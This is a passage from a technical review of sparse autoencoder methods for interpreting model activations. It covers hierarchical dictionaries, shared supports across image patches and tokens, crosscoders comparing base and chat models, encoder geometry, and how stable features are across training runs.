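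Costa and colleagues define a stronger property, conditional orthogonality, in which each atom is perpendicular to every atom at other levels but may overlap with atoms at its own level. A large dictionary can't fully satisfy this. If the general atoms span the activation space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them. The weaker requirement, that a child be perpendicular to its own ancestors, is enough to fix the child's direction.

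Cao and colleagues instead add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear classifier to detect the inputs on which the child fires and take its weights as the child concept's direction, d*. With unit-length vectors, the score of a pair is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

Both atoms must therefore help rebuild the child concept. The time feature scores poorly as a parent of the political feature because its atom has little in common with the political direction.

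They also analyse why cumulative reconstruction favours such pairs. Let S_p and S_c be the cosines of the parent and child atoms with d*, and suppose the two atoms are perpendicular. At the best strengths, an ordinary SAE has error 1 − S_p² − S_c², while the cumulative loss is 2 − 2S_p² − S_c².

| Parent and child cosines | Ordinary loss | Cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (unrelated parent) | 0 | 1 |
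| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 (parent represents the child concept alone) | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in these cases, while the cumulative loss rules out the unrelated parent. But the cumulative loss is lowest when the parent fully represents the child concept. Having several children probably prevents this in practice, because the parent can't point in all their directions at once, but the proof covers only one child.

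The condition also doesn't distinguish a true child atom from an absorbed one. Suppose d* lies halfway between the directions for "animal" and "dog". The true atoms both have a cosine of 0.71 with it, so the score is 0.71. If the child atom instead points along the sum of the two directions, its cosine rises to 1, but the score stays at 0.71 because the parent's cosine hasn't changed. The cumulative loss does more to distinguish the two cases. When the parent has the strength that best reconstructs an input on its own, the remainder is perpendicular to the parent's atom, and the child has to supply that remainder. In a two-layer Tree SAE, the average absolute cosine between parents and children was 0.044, not far above the 0.03 expected for random directions. But the average was also low, at 0.060, for a flat SAE's own pairs, so low cosines alone don't show that the tree is right.

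### Encoding one atom at a time

Costa and colleagues change the encoder instead of the loss. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older signal processing algorithm:

1. Start with the whole activation as the remainder.
2. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the remainder.
3. Use that inner product as the atom's strength, and subtract the atom's contribution.
4. Repeat with the new remainder for a set number of steps.

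If the parent's atom is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), an encoder given the activation (3, 2) first selects the parent at strength 3. This leaves (0, 2), from which the encoder selects the child at strength 2. Because each step removes what the encoder has already found, later steps can detect features that a one-pass encoder would miss because of interference. Extra steps also never increase the error, so researchers can choose the number of active features after training.

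Each remainder is perpendicular to the atom just selected but not always to earlier ones, though Costa and colleagues found that in practice it was nearly perpendicular to those too. They tested MP-SAE on data with a planted tree of concepts, in which three of the 11 general concepts had three children each. Standard SAEs absorbed the parent concepts into their children's features. Only MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlaps between siblings, and it no longer did so once those overlaps became large.

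However, the algorithm doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because an absorbed dictionary encodes a dog in one step instead of two. It also doesn't always select the general concept first. For example, it would select the child before the parent when the activation is (2, 3). Success on a planted tree therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will recover a hierarchy in a real model.

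### Linking separate dictionaries

*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan et al., 2026) treats splitting as a source of information. The researchers train four SAEs together, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features, and each SAE reconstructs the activation on its own. Every 5,000 training steps, they match each feature in the three larger SAEs to the most similar feature in the next smaller SAE. That feature becomes its parent, unless the match is among the weakest 20%, in which case the feature stays unattached. The resulting structure is a forest.

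An additional loss pushes each parent feature's contribution to equal the sum of its children's contributions. Training also swaps some parents for their children when reconstructing an activation, which encourages parents and children to be interchangeable. In one tree, a feature for science and technology has a child for scientific disciplines, which has separate children for the word "science" and for names such as "biology".

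This design resolves the ambiguity about the child's direction in the opposite way from Muchane and colleagues. In their design, a "corgi" atom contains only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In the forest, the children have to replace the parent, so the "corgi" atom must include the "dog" direction. A child's atom therefore means something different in each convention, even though both can reconstruct the same activations.

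### Effects on absorption and reconstruction

The table compares each design with flat SAEs. The Tree SAE and matching pursuit results come from the same experiments by Cao and colleagues. Each of the other rows comes from the design's own paper.

| Design | Language model | Absorption | Reconstruction | Interpretability and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Gemma-2-2B | Lower | Slightly worse | Better for detecting and erasing concepts |
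| Mixture of experts | Gemma-2-2B | Lower | Better | Examples of similar or better quality |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 small | Lower, similar to Matryoshka | Better than flat and Matryoshka | Similar to Matryoshka |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 small | Higher | Best of the four designs tested | Lower |
| Feature forest | Gemma-2-2B | Lower in large dictionaries | Almost unchanged | Similar |

Most of these designs reduce absorption, and the benefit grows with dictionary size. At 16,384 features, the forest's absorption score (higher is better) was 0.922, compared with 0.844 for separately trained SAEs. At 2,048 features there was no benefit (0.983 compared with 0.988). Explained variance at the larger size was nearly the same, at 71.0% for the forest and 71.2% for the separate SAEs.

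Muchane and colleagues also tested whether features carry over between languages. They translated sentences and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. On average, an English sentence and its French translation shared 3.8 of these features with the mixture of experts and 3.1 with a flat SAE. The model itself represents much of its grammar the same way across languages, so the higher overlap is probably more faithful to the model.

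The reconstruction advantage of the mixture of experts is less certain. It keeps 32 parents and up to one child for each, so as many as 64 atoms contribute to a reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with a flat SAE, giving both almost the same total number of features and 64 active features. The mixture of experts left slightly more variance unexplained on activations from the image model CLIP (11.5% against 11.0%) and clearly more on DINOv2 activations (26.5% against 20.3%).

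Far more parent-child pairs also met both the parent rule and the reconstruction condition in Tree SAEs than in the other designs. This is partly expected, because Cao and colleagues designed both the method and the score around those two conditions. Some pairs in the learned trees still failed to meet both, and Tree SAEs had more dead features than the other SAEs.

### Testing the hierarchies themselves

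A hierarchy can have a low absorption score and still not make sense. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements for a sensible hierarchy, based partly on research on taxonomies, and a way to measure each one without human labels.

| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | Similarity of the images that activate it |
| Children are more specific than parents | Share of pairs in which the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
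| Siblings are related | Similarity of the siblings' average images |
| A child implies its parent | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| The parent is at least as strong | How often this holds when both are active |
| Parents usually come with a child | How often an active parent has an active child |
| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

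The measure of specificity put 94% of pairs in the right order when tested on the ImageNet categories, which people had already arranged in a hierarchy. Not every requirement should hold for every image, because a model may be more confident that an image shows an egg than that the egg belongs under "chicken". In that case the parent, "chicken", can reasonably be weaker than "egg".

The researchers trained six kinds of SAE, with about 6,144 features each, on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B, using three random seeds for each training setup. Only the mixture of experts has explicit parents. For the other designs, they linked a child feature to a parent if at least 90% of the child's total activation fell on images where the parent was also active, and then removed redundant links and very small groups. This threshold largely guarantees that the parent is active when the child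 is, so the other measurements are more informative.

Even in a flat TopK SAE, about a third of the features on CLIP formed a hierarchy, in which children were more specific than their parents and siblings were related. But parents rarely had an active child, and their strengths often didn't match their children's.

Grandien and colleagues tested two Matryoshka designs. The first, Bussmann and colleagues' nested dictionaries, improved how parent and child features fired together, but the child features were hardly more specific than chance. The second uses the whole dictionary but must reconstruct each activation several times, with 64, 128 and so on up to all 6,144 features active. It produced the largest recovered hierarchy, with 3,341 features, over 1,100 of them at the third level or deeper. One branch led from birds to chickens and then to roosters, hens and eggs. Part of this depth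 is probably duplication, since about 1,700 features had a sibling that fired on mostly the same images.

In the mixture of experts, parent features were typically more specific than their children, and many children responded to no recognisable concept. This test used 361 parents and image activations, while Muchane and colleagues used thousands of parents and text, so the result may not carry over to their setting. But they rely mainly on examples to show that their child features are meaningful, and their systematic tests concern absorption and overlap between languages.

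Matching pursuit left only 6.1% of the variance in CLIP activations unexplained, far less than any other design, yet its features formed no hierarchy. Similar features rarely fired together, probably because subtracting one removes most of what would activate the other. This fits the high absorption that Cao and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit may be a good way to find active features, but it isn't enough to create a hierarchy.

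In every tested design that had a hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues found that many parents became weaker as their children became stronger, even though both stayed active. They call this soft absorption. A rule that checks only whether the parent is above zero can't prevent it. They didn't test Tree SAEs or the forest, but the Tree SAE's gate uses this check, so any protection would have to come from its cumulative loss.

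### Concepts with several parents

A strict tree also gives each concept only one parent, though many concepts belong under more than one. A red triangle is both a red thing and a triangle, and Stanford belongs under "university" as well as "Bay Area", where Muchane and colleagues found it. Tree SAEs, the mixture of experts and the forest all have this restriction. If "Stanford" sits under "Bay Area", the parent rule keeps the "Bay Area" feature active when "Stanford" fires, but it doesn't stop "Stanford" from absorbing "university". Adding a second copy of "Stanford" under "university" would restore that link but duplicate the feature.

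The recovered hierarchies suggest that features often have more than one parent. Grandien and colleagues allow a feature to have several. On CLIP, dividing the number of links by the number of features with a parent gives an average of 1.5 parents for the flat SAE, 1.8 for nested dictionaries and 2.1 for the deeper Matryoshka version. Near-duplicate parents inflate these averages, so the averages don't prove that the concepts themselves have several parents, but they give little support to a rule of exactly one parent.

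Matryoshka SAEs avoid the problem because they never assign parents. A specific feature can fire alongside any number of general ones, and a researcher can work out the links afterwards. The tree penalty could be similarly extended by placing a feature in the group of every ancestor. If the feature is perpendicular to each of its parents, its direction remains unique.

However, the conflict with sparsity gets worse when a concept has several parents. A concept with two separate chains of two ancestors needs five active features, so six such concepts would nearly fill a budget of 32. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without it. They also propose fixing only the top levels in advance and letting the lower ones form during training, which would limit how much of the hierarchy researchers have to guess.

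## The case for shared supports

A shared support relates the codes of several inputs, whereas a hierarchy relates the features within one code. The argument for sharing is that related inputs usually express the same concepts. If a lawn fills half of a photograph, dozens of neighbouring patches contain grass, and coding each patch separately leaves most of the evidence for grass unused.

Suppose an atom for grass is perpendicular to the other atoms and has inner products of 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 with four neighbouring patches. An L1 penalty with a threshold of 0.5 treats each value separately. The row penalty applies the block threshold from grouped sparsity to all four values together.

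| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Coded separately (L1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Coded together (row penalty) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

When the four patches are coded separately, the grass feature fires on only two of them. On the other two, the grass is either missing from the reconstruction or represented by other features, which fragments the concept. Sharing a support across inputs can also determine which atoms are active when a single input is not enough to do so, as the joint-sparsity bound shows for known dictionaries.

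An ordinary SAE can't use such relations. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the SAE's loss, so the loss doesn't favour a feature that covers a region over one that covers scattered pieces of it. But the activations do depend on the image's layout. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

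### Grouping the patches of an image

The Structured Sparse AutoEncoder of Liao and colleagues divides each image into regions and encourages the patches in a region to use the same features. To find the regions, it uses the attention weights of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which set how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The distance between two patches is

d = d_A × (d_S)^α

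where d_A is small if the patches attend strongly to each other, on average over all layers, and d_S is their distance on the image grid. Both run from 0 to 1. With α at 0.02, position is only a slight correction, since halving the grid distance lowers d by about 1.4%. A clustering algorithm then starts from single patches and repeatedly merges the closest clusters.

Training adds two penalties to a TopK SAE. Both depend only on whether a feature is active, not on how strongly, which avoids shrinking the strengths. Let n_gj be the number of patches in region g on which feature j is active. Apart from constant factors, the penalties are

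Group penalty: Σ_g Σⱼ √n_gj

Exclusive penalty: Σⱼ (Σ_g √n_gj)²

The group penalty is the row penalty applied to each region. One feature that covers nine patches has a penalty of 3, while nine features that cover one patch each have a total penalty of 9. The exclusive penalty discourages a feature from spreading over several regions. A feature that fires on nine patches has a penalty of 9 if they all lie in one region and 27 if they are split evenly among three.

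At layer 15, the two penalties raised the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region from 0.516 to 0.594, where 1 is a perfect match. The SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance, with roughly 180 to 215 active features instead of 256. But the regions used for scoring come from the same clustering procedure as those used in training, so the higher overlap shows that the penalties worked as intended without showing that the regions correspond to the model's concepts.

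Most of the gain also seems to come from the exclusive penalty. Liao and colleagues tested each penalty alone and measured agreement within regions as well, meaning the overlap between the features active on two patches of the same region.

| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
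| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The group penalty, the one that rewards sharing, barely changed either measure by itself. With both penalties, patches in the same region agreed less than in the plain SAE. This may be because the TopK encoder still selects features for each patch separately, so the penalties can affect sharing only through the learned weights.

The exclusive penalty may also split concepts. If two dogs occupy separate regions of nine patches each, the penalty is 36 for a single dog feature but 18 in total for a separate feature for each dog. In one photograph, the structured SAE distinguished individual people, whereas the plain SAE had a single feature for people. Liao and colleagues count this as a finer concept, but splitting the feature would lower the penalty even if the model made no such distinction.

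The SAE also encodes text tokens, and the researchers expected cleaner visual features to match the text better. Among features that respond to both images and text, the share with matching meanings rose at every layer tested, for example from 32.2% to 34.8% at layer 15. But far fewer features responded to both, and their share at that layer fell from 68.1% to 40.4%. Multiplying the two rates shows that features with matching meanings fell from about 22% to 14% of all features with an identifiable meaning. This product fell at three of the four layers.

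### A smooth stream and a local stream

Spatial-SAE, the method of Mencattini and colleagues, needs no region boundaries. It writes the code of each patch as the sum of a smooth code s, which should change little between neighbours, and an innovation code r for local details such as edges and small objects. For one feature in an image of only two patches, the added penalties are proportional to

(s₁ − s₂)² and (r₁ + r₂)²

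A feature that is active at strength 1 on both patches has a penalty of 0 in the smooth code and 4 in the innovation code. If it is active on only one patch, the penalty is 1 in either code. The smooth penalty favours equal strengths as well as a shared support.

The encoder estimates a patch's smooth code from up to 12 nearby patches, without using the patch itself, and then encodes what remains unexplained as the innovation code. Each stream has its own atoms. In the TopK version for real activations, the smooth stream gets 14 of the 16 active features. The researchers chose this split mainly because it gave a good match with labelled objects.

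Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on planted concepts. Each image was a 16 × 16 grid that contained nine smooth concepts, made by blurring random noise, and four local ones, made from small spots. The concepts weren't generated from the exact prior behind Spatial-SAE, so the test shows whether the method tolerates some mismatch. They compared Spatial-SAE with a plain SAE 300 times for each type of encoder. Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts better in every comparison with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (a ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature), and in 85% of comparisons with plain ReLU.

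However, Spatial-SAE had a large advantage in this test because it received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, whereas the plain SAE received only their sum. In a related experiment with TopK, a model given the separate parts but no spatial penalties beat the plain SAE in 98% of settings. Adding the penalties improved the result further in 91% of settings at the weakest strength and 79% at the strongest. The mismatch was also mild. Every dataset still combined smooth regions with local spots, so the test doesn't show what happens when neighbouring patches are unrelated.

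The true split is unknown for real DINOv2 activations, so the encoder has to estimate it. For each object category, the researchers compared the best-matching feature with a linear classifier for that category. The table gives the TopK SAE feature's F1 score as a percentage of the classifier's.

| SAE | Active features per patch | Variance explained | Score relative to classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
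| Plain | 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Plain | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial | 64 | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

With 16 active features, Spatial-SAE matches the categories better than a plain SAE but explains much less of the variance. Allowing more active features raises the explained variance but reduces the advantage in matching categories. At 256 active features, Spatial-SAE does about as well on both measures as a plain SAE with 16.

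Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong criterion, because an SAE can often reconstruct better by mixing concepts. Experiments support this argument, since a flat SAE with too few active features reconstructed better than the correct dictionary. But the plain SAE's lead in explained variance grows from 11 percentage points for the coarsest patterns in an image to 37 for the finest, so the shared-support method is best suited to finding whole objects and surfaces.

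The local stream is still useful. At the penalty strength the researchers chose, a version without it, which smoothed the whole code, scored 6.1 points lower on average. The main gains also carried over to a second set of labelled photographs without new tuning, though they were smaller for some encoders.

### What earlier tokens predict

In text, the related inputs are successive tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the 500 preceding activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22%. Activations also vary in more independent directions later in a text, as context accumulates. An ordinary SAE's prior fits neither fact, because it assumes that the codes of different tokens are independent and that about the same number of features are active at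 every position.

The growing number of directions can make features unreliable. If the activations around some point vary in more independent directions than the SAE has active features, no single support can reconstruct them all. Lubana and colleagues prove that nearby activations must then have different supports if the reconstruction error is low. A feature may therefore switch off partway through a passage even though its concept is still present.

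Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part that use the same dictionary:

x_t ≈ D z_pred + D z_novel

An attention layer computes the predictable code from the codes of earlier tokens, using the current activation to select the relevant ones. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then codes the remainder, and only this novel code has to be sparse. The method still assumes that the novel codes of different tokens are independent, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

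On Gemma-2-2B, Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. To see what each code captured, the researchers split the activations for a text into a slowly changing and a quickly changing component with equal energy. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each component.

| Code | Match with slow component | Match with fast component |
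|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Ordinary SAEs mostly capture what changes from one token to the next, while the predictable code captures the larger units of a text. In 50 generated stories, its values were much more similar within an event than between events. It also grouped words correctly in sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, while SAE codes grouped them according to the misleading first reading.

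Part of this result follows from the design, because combining information from many earlier tokens makes almost any code change more slowly. An experiment that altered the model's predictions is better evidence. After reading a long random walk through a small network of words, the model tended to predict neighbouring words in that network. The researchers then used each type of code to replace the representation of the current word with that of another. With the predictable code, the predictions changed as expected for four of the nine words, while none of the other codes could produce such changes.

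Any number of features in the predictable code may be active, so it isn't a shared support in the strict sense. Lubana and colleagues interpret this code through its overall geometry, and show readable individual features only for the novel code. On web text, the predictable part makes up about 80% of the reconstruction by length. By itself, however, it explains only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the novel part. Most of the variation between activations therefore lies in the part that each token does not share with its context.

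The benefit also depends on the layer. The main experiments used layers near the middle of the models, but about four-fifths of the way through a Llama model, the novel part came to dominate during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that later layers discard context that is no longer needed to predict the next token. If so, an ordinary SAE might suit those layers well.

### One code for several layers or models

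A crosscoder computes a single code for a token's activations across several layers or models. It multiplies that code by a separate dictionary for each layer or model, so every feature has one atom in each dictionary. This is stricter than a shared support because the activations share the strengths of the features as well as which ones are active. If a feature doubles in strength, its contribution doubles in every layer or model.

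Researchers use crosscoders to compare a base model with a version trained for chat. The atoms can have any length, and the length of a feature's atom in each model shows how much the feature contributes there. If the base atom has a length near zero, the feature looks unique to the chat model. This conclusion depends on how the sparsity penalty combines the two lengths. For a feature with strength zⱼ, the two common choices are

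L1: zⱼ (‖dⱼ in base‖ + ‖dⱼ in chat‖)

L2: zⱼ √(‖dⱼ in base‖² + ‖dⱼ in chat‖²)

Suppose that a concept, when present, contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's. With squared reconstruction errors and λ = 0.5, the best lengths at a feature strength of 1 are as follows.

| | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| True contribution | 1 | 0.20 |
| L1 combination | 0.75 | 0 |
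| L2 combination | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The L1 version subtracts the same amount from both lengths, which removes the smaller one and makes the concept look unique to the chat model even though the base model has it too. The L2 version shrinks both lengths in proportion, so the concept still looks shared.

L1 also doesn't favor using one feature rather than two for a concept that both models share. The penalty is 2 for a single feature with an atom of length 1 in each model, and it is also 2 for two features that each have an atom of length 1 in only one model. The shared concept can therefore show up as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Under L2, the penalty for the single feature is only 1.41.

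The L2 version errs in the other direction. It doesn't push a small base atom all the way to zero, so a feature unique to the chat model can keep a base atom that fits only noise. It may also merge two different concepts, one from each model, if they tend to occur on the same inputs.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this L1 error happens in practice, with L1 crosscoders wrongly labeling features as unique to the chat-tuned model. Their BatchTopK crosscoder does not penalize the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, one for each model. Its loss contains only the reconstruction errors for the two models and a term that revives inactive features. To choose which features stay active in a batch, it scores each one by multiplying its activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths.

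This change addresses both causes of the error. Because no penalty shrinks the base atom, its length in the example could stay at 0.2. The change also discourages splitting a common concept into two features, since the pair takes up two of the limited places in the code.

The same problem would affect a crosscoder trained on several layers. If a concept contributes 0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 in five successive layers, the L1 penalty from the example leaves 0, 0.15, 0.75, 0.35 and 0. The feature would seem to begin and end sharply and to exist in only three layers, although the concept contributes gradually across all five.

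### One dictionary for several models

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, instead translate the activations of several models into a common space before training an SAE. They started with four small language models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. Each model has its own linear maps into and out of the 3,072-dimensional space, and all the models share two small networks that organise it.

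Researchers train the maps on activations that different models produce for the same text. Each vector in the common space must reconstruct both the activation it came from and the other models' corresponding activations. Another loss pulls vectors for the same text together and pushes those for different texts apart. To add another model, researchers fit its two maps and leave everything else unchanged.

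Kim and colleagues then trained one TopK SAE, with 32,768 features and 32 active at a time, on vectors from all four models. When two models read the same text, they shared about 24 of their 32 active features, or about 60% of the features active in either model. By chance, they would share almost none. The overlap was just as high for a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to train the SAE.

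The maps had already brought the models' vectors closer together, so high overlap doesn't show that the models would have produced the same features separately. The published examples, such as a feature for nationalities, also come from a group that Kim and colleagues selected for high agreement.

The shared dictionary also loses information that the models use. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40 nats, two to six times the increase from an SAE of the same size trained on that model alone. Sending activations through the common space without an SAE changed the loss by at most 0.04 nats, so most of the increase comes from the dictionary. The dictionary may be too small to include concepts specific to one model. Another possible reason is that the maps rescale the activations, so that the SAE's features represent directions that matter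 less to each model.

### Brief, local and model-specific concepts

Sharing strengthens the evidence for concepts that recur, so it favors them over brief ones. A concept with strength a on n inputs of a group survives the row penalty only if a√n exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a concept needs a strength above 0.125 if it appears on 16 patches, but above 0.5 if it appears on only one.

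A concept that appears in only one patch is no harder to recover than under L1 with the same threshold. But recurring features pass the threshold more easily, so the codes contain more of them. A researcher who raises the threshold to restore the original sparsity will lose concepts that appear in few patches. This is a particular concern for clusters of inputs in anomaly detection, where the goal is to find the exceptional input.

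The row penalty can also blur the location of a concept. Suppose the atom for "bird" has an inner product of 1 with the patch that shows a bird, and 0.1 with three patches of empty sky because of interference from other concepts. L1 sets the three small values to zero, but the row penalty roughly halves all four, so the bird feature also fires faintly on the sky.

Too much smoothing can destroy the concepts that Spatial-SAE recovers. When Mencattini and colleagues raised the smoothing penalty from 10 to 100 times their chosen strength, the match with object categories fell by a median of 43 percentage points, but their measure of how well the codes followed image regions rose by 16 points. Smooth activation maps are therefore weak evidence that a feature has captured the right concept.

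A BatchTopK crosscoder can miss concepts that only one model has. A feature with atoms of length 1 in both models scores twice as high as an equally active feature with such an atom only in the chat model. When features compete for limited places, the crosscoder drops the chat-only feature first. This helps keep total reconstruction error low, but researchers are often looking for chat-only features.

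Some pairs of models may have too little in common for this kind of sharing. Before building their common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama's activations and those of each of nine candidate models, then tested whether each map could pick out the matching text among 4,096. The maps succeeded at least 98.6% of the time for four candidates, but less than 5% of the time for the other five, which included Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The researchers left those five out, so the 60% overlap applies only to models whose activations already had a close linear correspondence with Llama's.

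## Does the structure belong to the model or to the method?

A method that places its features in a tree will return a tree for any network, even one whose activations contain no hierarchy. Methods that impose blocks or shared supports have the same problem. A plausible tree or a readable group is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has that structure, and researchers disagree about how much of the structure they recover was already in the model.

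Cao and colleagues present Tree SAEs as a way to uncover hierarchies that language models already encode. On this view, a prior that matches the model helps training find structure that already exists. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE assumes some arrangement of concepts, so its design "determines what can be seen at all".

Both views could be right. A prior can hide structure that the model has and impose structure that it lacks, but each claim needs its own evidence.

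### How an encoder limits what a feature can detect

Hindupur and colleagues describe an encoder as two steps. The first uses a matrix and a bias to compute a score for every feature. The second replaces the list of scores with the closest list in a permitted set. For a ReLU encoder, that set contains every list without negative numbers. A TopK encoder also limits the list to at most k non-zero entries, while JumpReLU combines ReLU with learned thresholds.

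The second step determines the shape of the region where a feature can fire. A ReLU feature with encoder vector w and bias b fires wherever w · x + b is positive, which is one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A TopK feature's score must also be among the k highest. Without biases, doubling an activation doubles every score and keeps their order, so the region consists of cones that start at the origin.

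A feature can match a concept exactly only if a region of this shape can separate the concept's activations from all others. Each encoder therefore corresponds to an assumption about the data. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence a duality. The assumption for ReLU and JumpReLU is that a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest. For TopK, it is that concepts differ in direction and all need the same number of features.

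Suppose that three concepts form small clusters in the same direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature can fire on the nearest cluster alone or the farthest alone, but not on the middle one alone, because no flat boundary separates it from both of its neighbours. A TopK feature without biases can't separate any of the three. A feature that fires on all three clusters still carries some information about the middle concept, because it fires with a different strength on each cluster.

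Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to avoid these limits. It stores a point for each feature and scores the feature by −λ times the squared distance between that point and the activation. It then subtracts from every score the one number that makes the feature strengths add up to 1 after negative results are set to zero. If the stored points in the example lie at 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 1, an activation at 2 has scores of −1, 0 and −1, so only the middle feature fires. The number of active features can also vary from one input to the next.

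The researchers compared the four encoders on two artificial datasets and on activations from two networks.

| Data | ReLU and JumpReLU | TopK | SpaDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters at different distances from the origin | F1 of 1 for a concept with a flat boundary, at most 0.5 for one without | Fairly poor for both | F1 of 1 for both |
| Five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions | Use more features for larger concepts | Low error only when k exceeds the concept's dimension | Nearly matches the true dimensions at some settings |
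| Parts of speech in a small transformer | Lower F1, with a different best sparsity for each | Needs a different k for each | Best features reach an F1 of 1 |
| Ten classes of photographs in DINOv2 | F1 varies by class | Features often fire together across classes | Highest F1 in every class |

A feature that fires on three equally common clusters, only one of which is the right concept, has an F1 of 0.5. The researchers designed the artificial datasets to break the encoders' assumptions, so these datasets show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The results from the two networks agree, but the researchers tested only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas most SAE research assumes that an activation is a sum of several. SpaDE makes its own assumption, that concepts lie far apart, and it split one of the planted clusters in two.

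These experiments show that the wrong encoder can hide a concept. They don't test whether a method can impose a relation between concepts, but a structured encoder can do so by construction. In a Tree SAE, a child feature can fire only on inputs where its parent fires, so observing that pattern is not evidence about the model.

### Agreement between training runs

If the features belong to the model, training runs that differ only in random seed should find the same ones, but often they don't. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as more features are active and rises with longer training.

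Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They paired the atoms of two TopK SAEs trained on a language model and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. They argue that researchers should routinely report such agreement, because otherwise every new SAE has to be interpreted from scratch. But an average can hide large differences between atoms. It would be about the same if two-thirds of them had matches at 0.97 and the rest only at 0.45.

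Features do tend to fall into two such classes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. All the runs used the same data order, which probably raised agreement.

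SAEs with similar dictionaries can still activate different features on the same token. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, TopK SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between matched atoms. But only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both. Each SAE used 40 features per token, so the two shared about 23. A researcher who explained one token with both SAEs would get two rather different lists of concepts.

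The paper adds three changes, one after another, to try to improve agreement. The first allows negative strengths. The second adds a penalty that pushes atoms with high scores on the same input towards being perpendicular. The third replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. Each cell gives the average cosine between matched atoms, followed by the overlap between supports.

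| Version | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms, the full version agreed almost perfectly between runs. Part of this gain comes from matching the encoder to the data, since the planted strengths could be negative and TopK can't represent both signs with a single atom. On real activations, allowing negative strengths improved agreement on Pythia but slightly increased the reconstruction error. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both models and the lowest agreement between supports. So low error doesn't always come with high agreement, although the paper's theorem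 guarantees agreement when the error is close enough to zero.

### Which features recur

Song and colleagues found that features that fire often are more consistent between runs. In the GPT-2 experiments, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Automated descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose descriptions more often referred to phrases or broader meanings.

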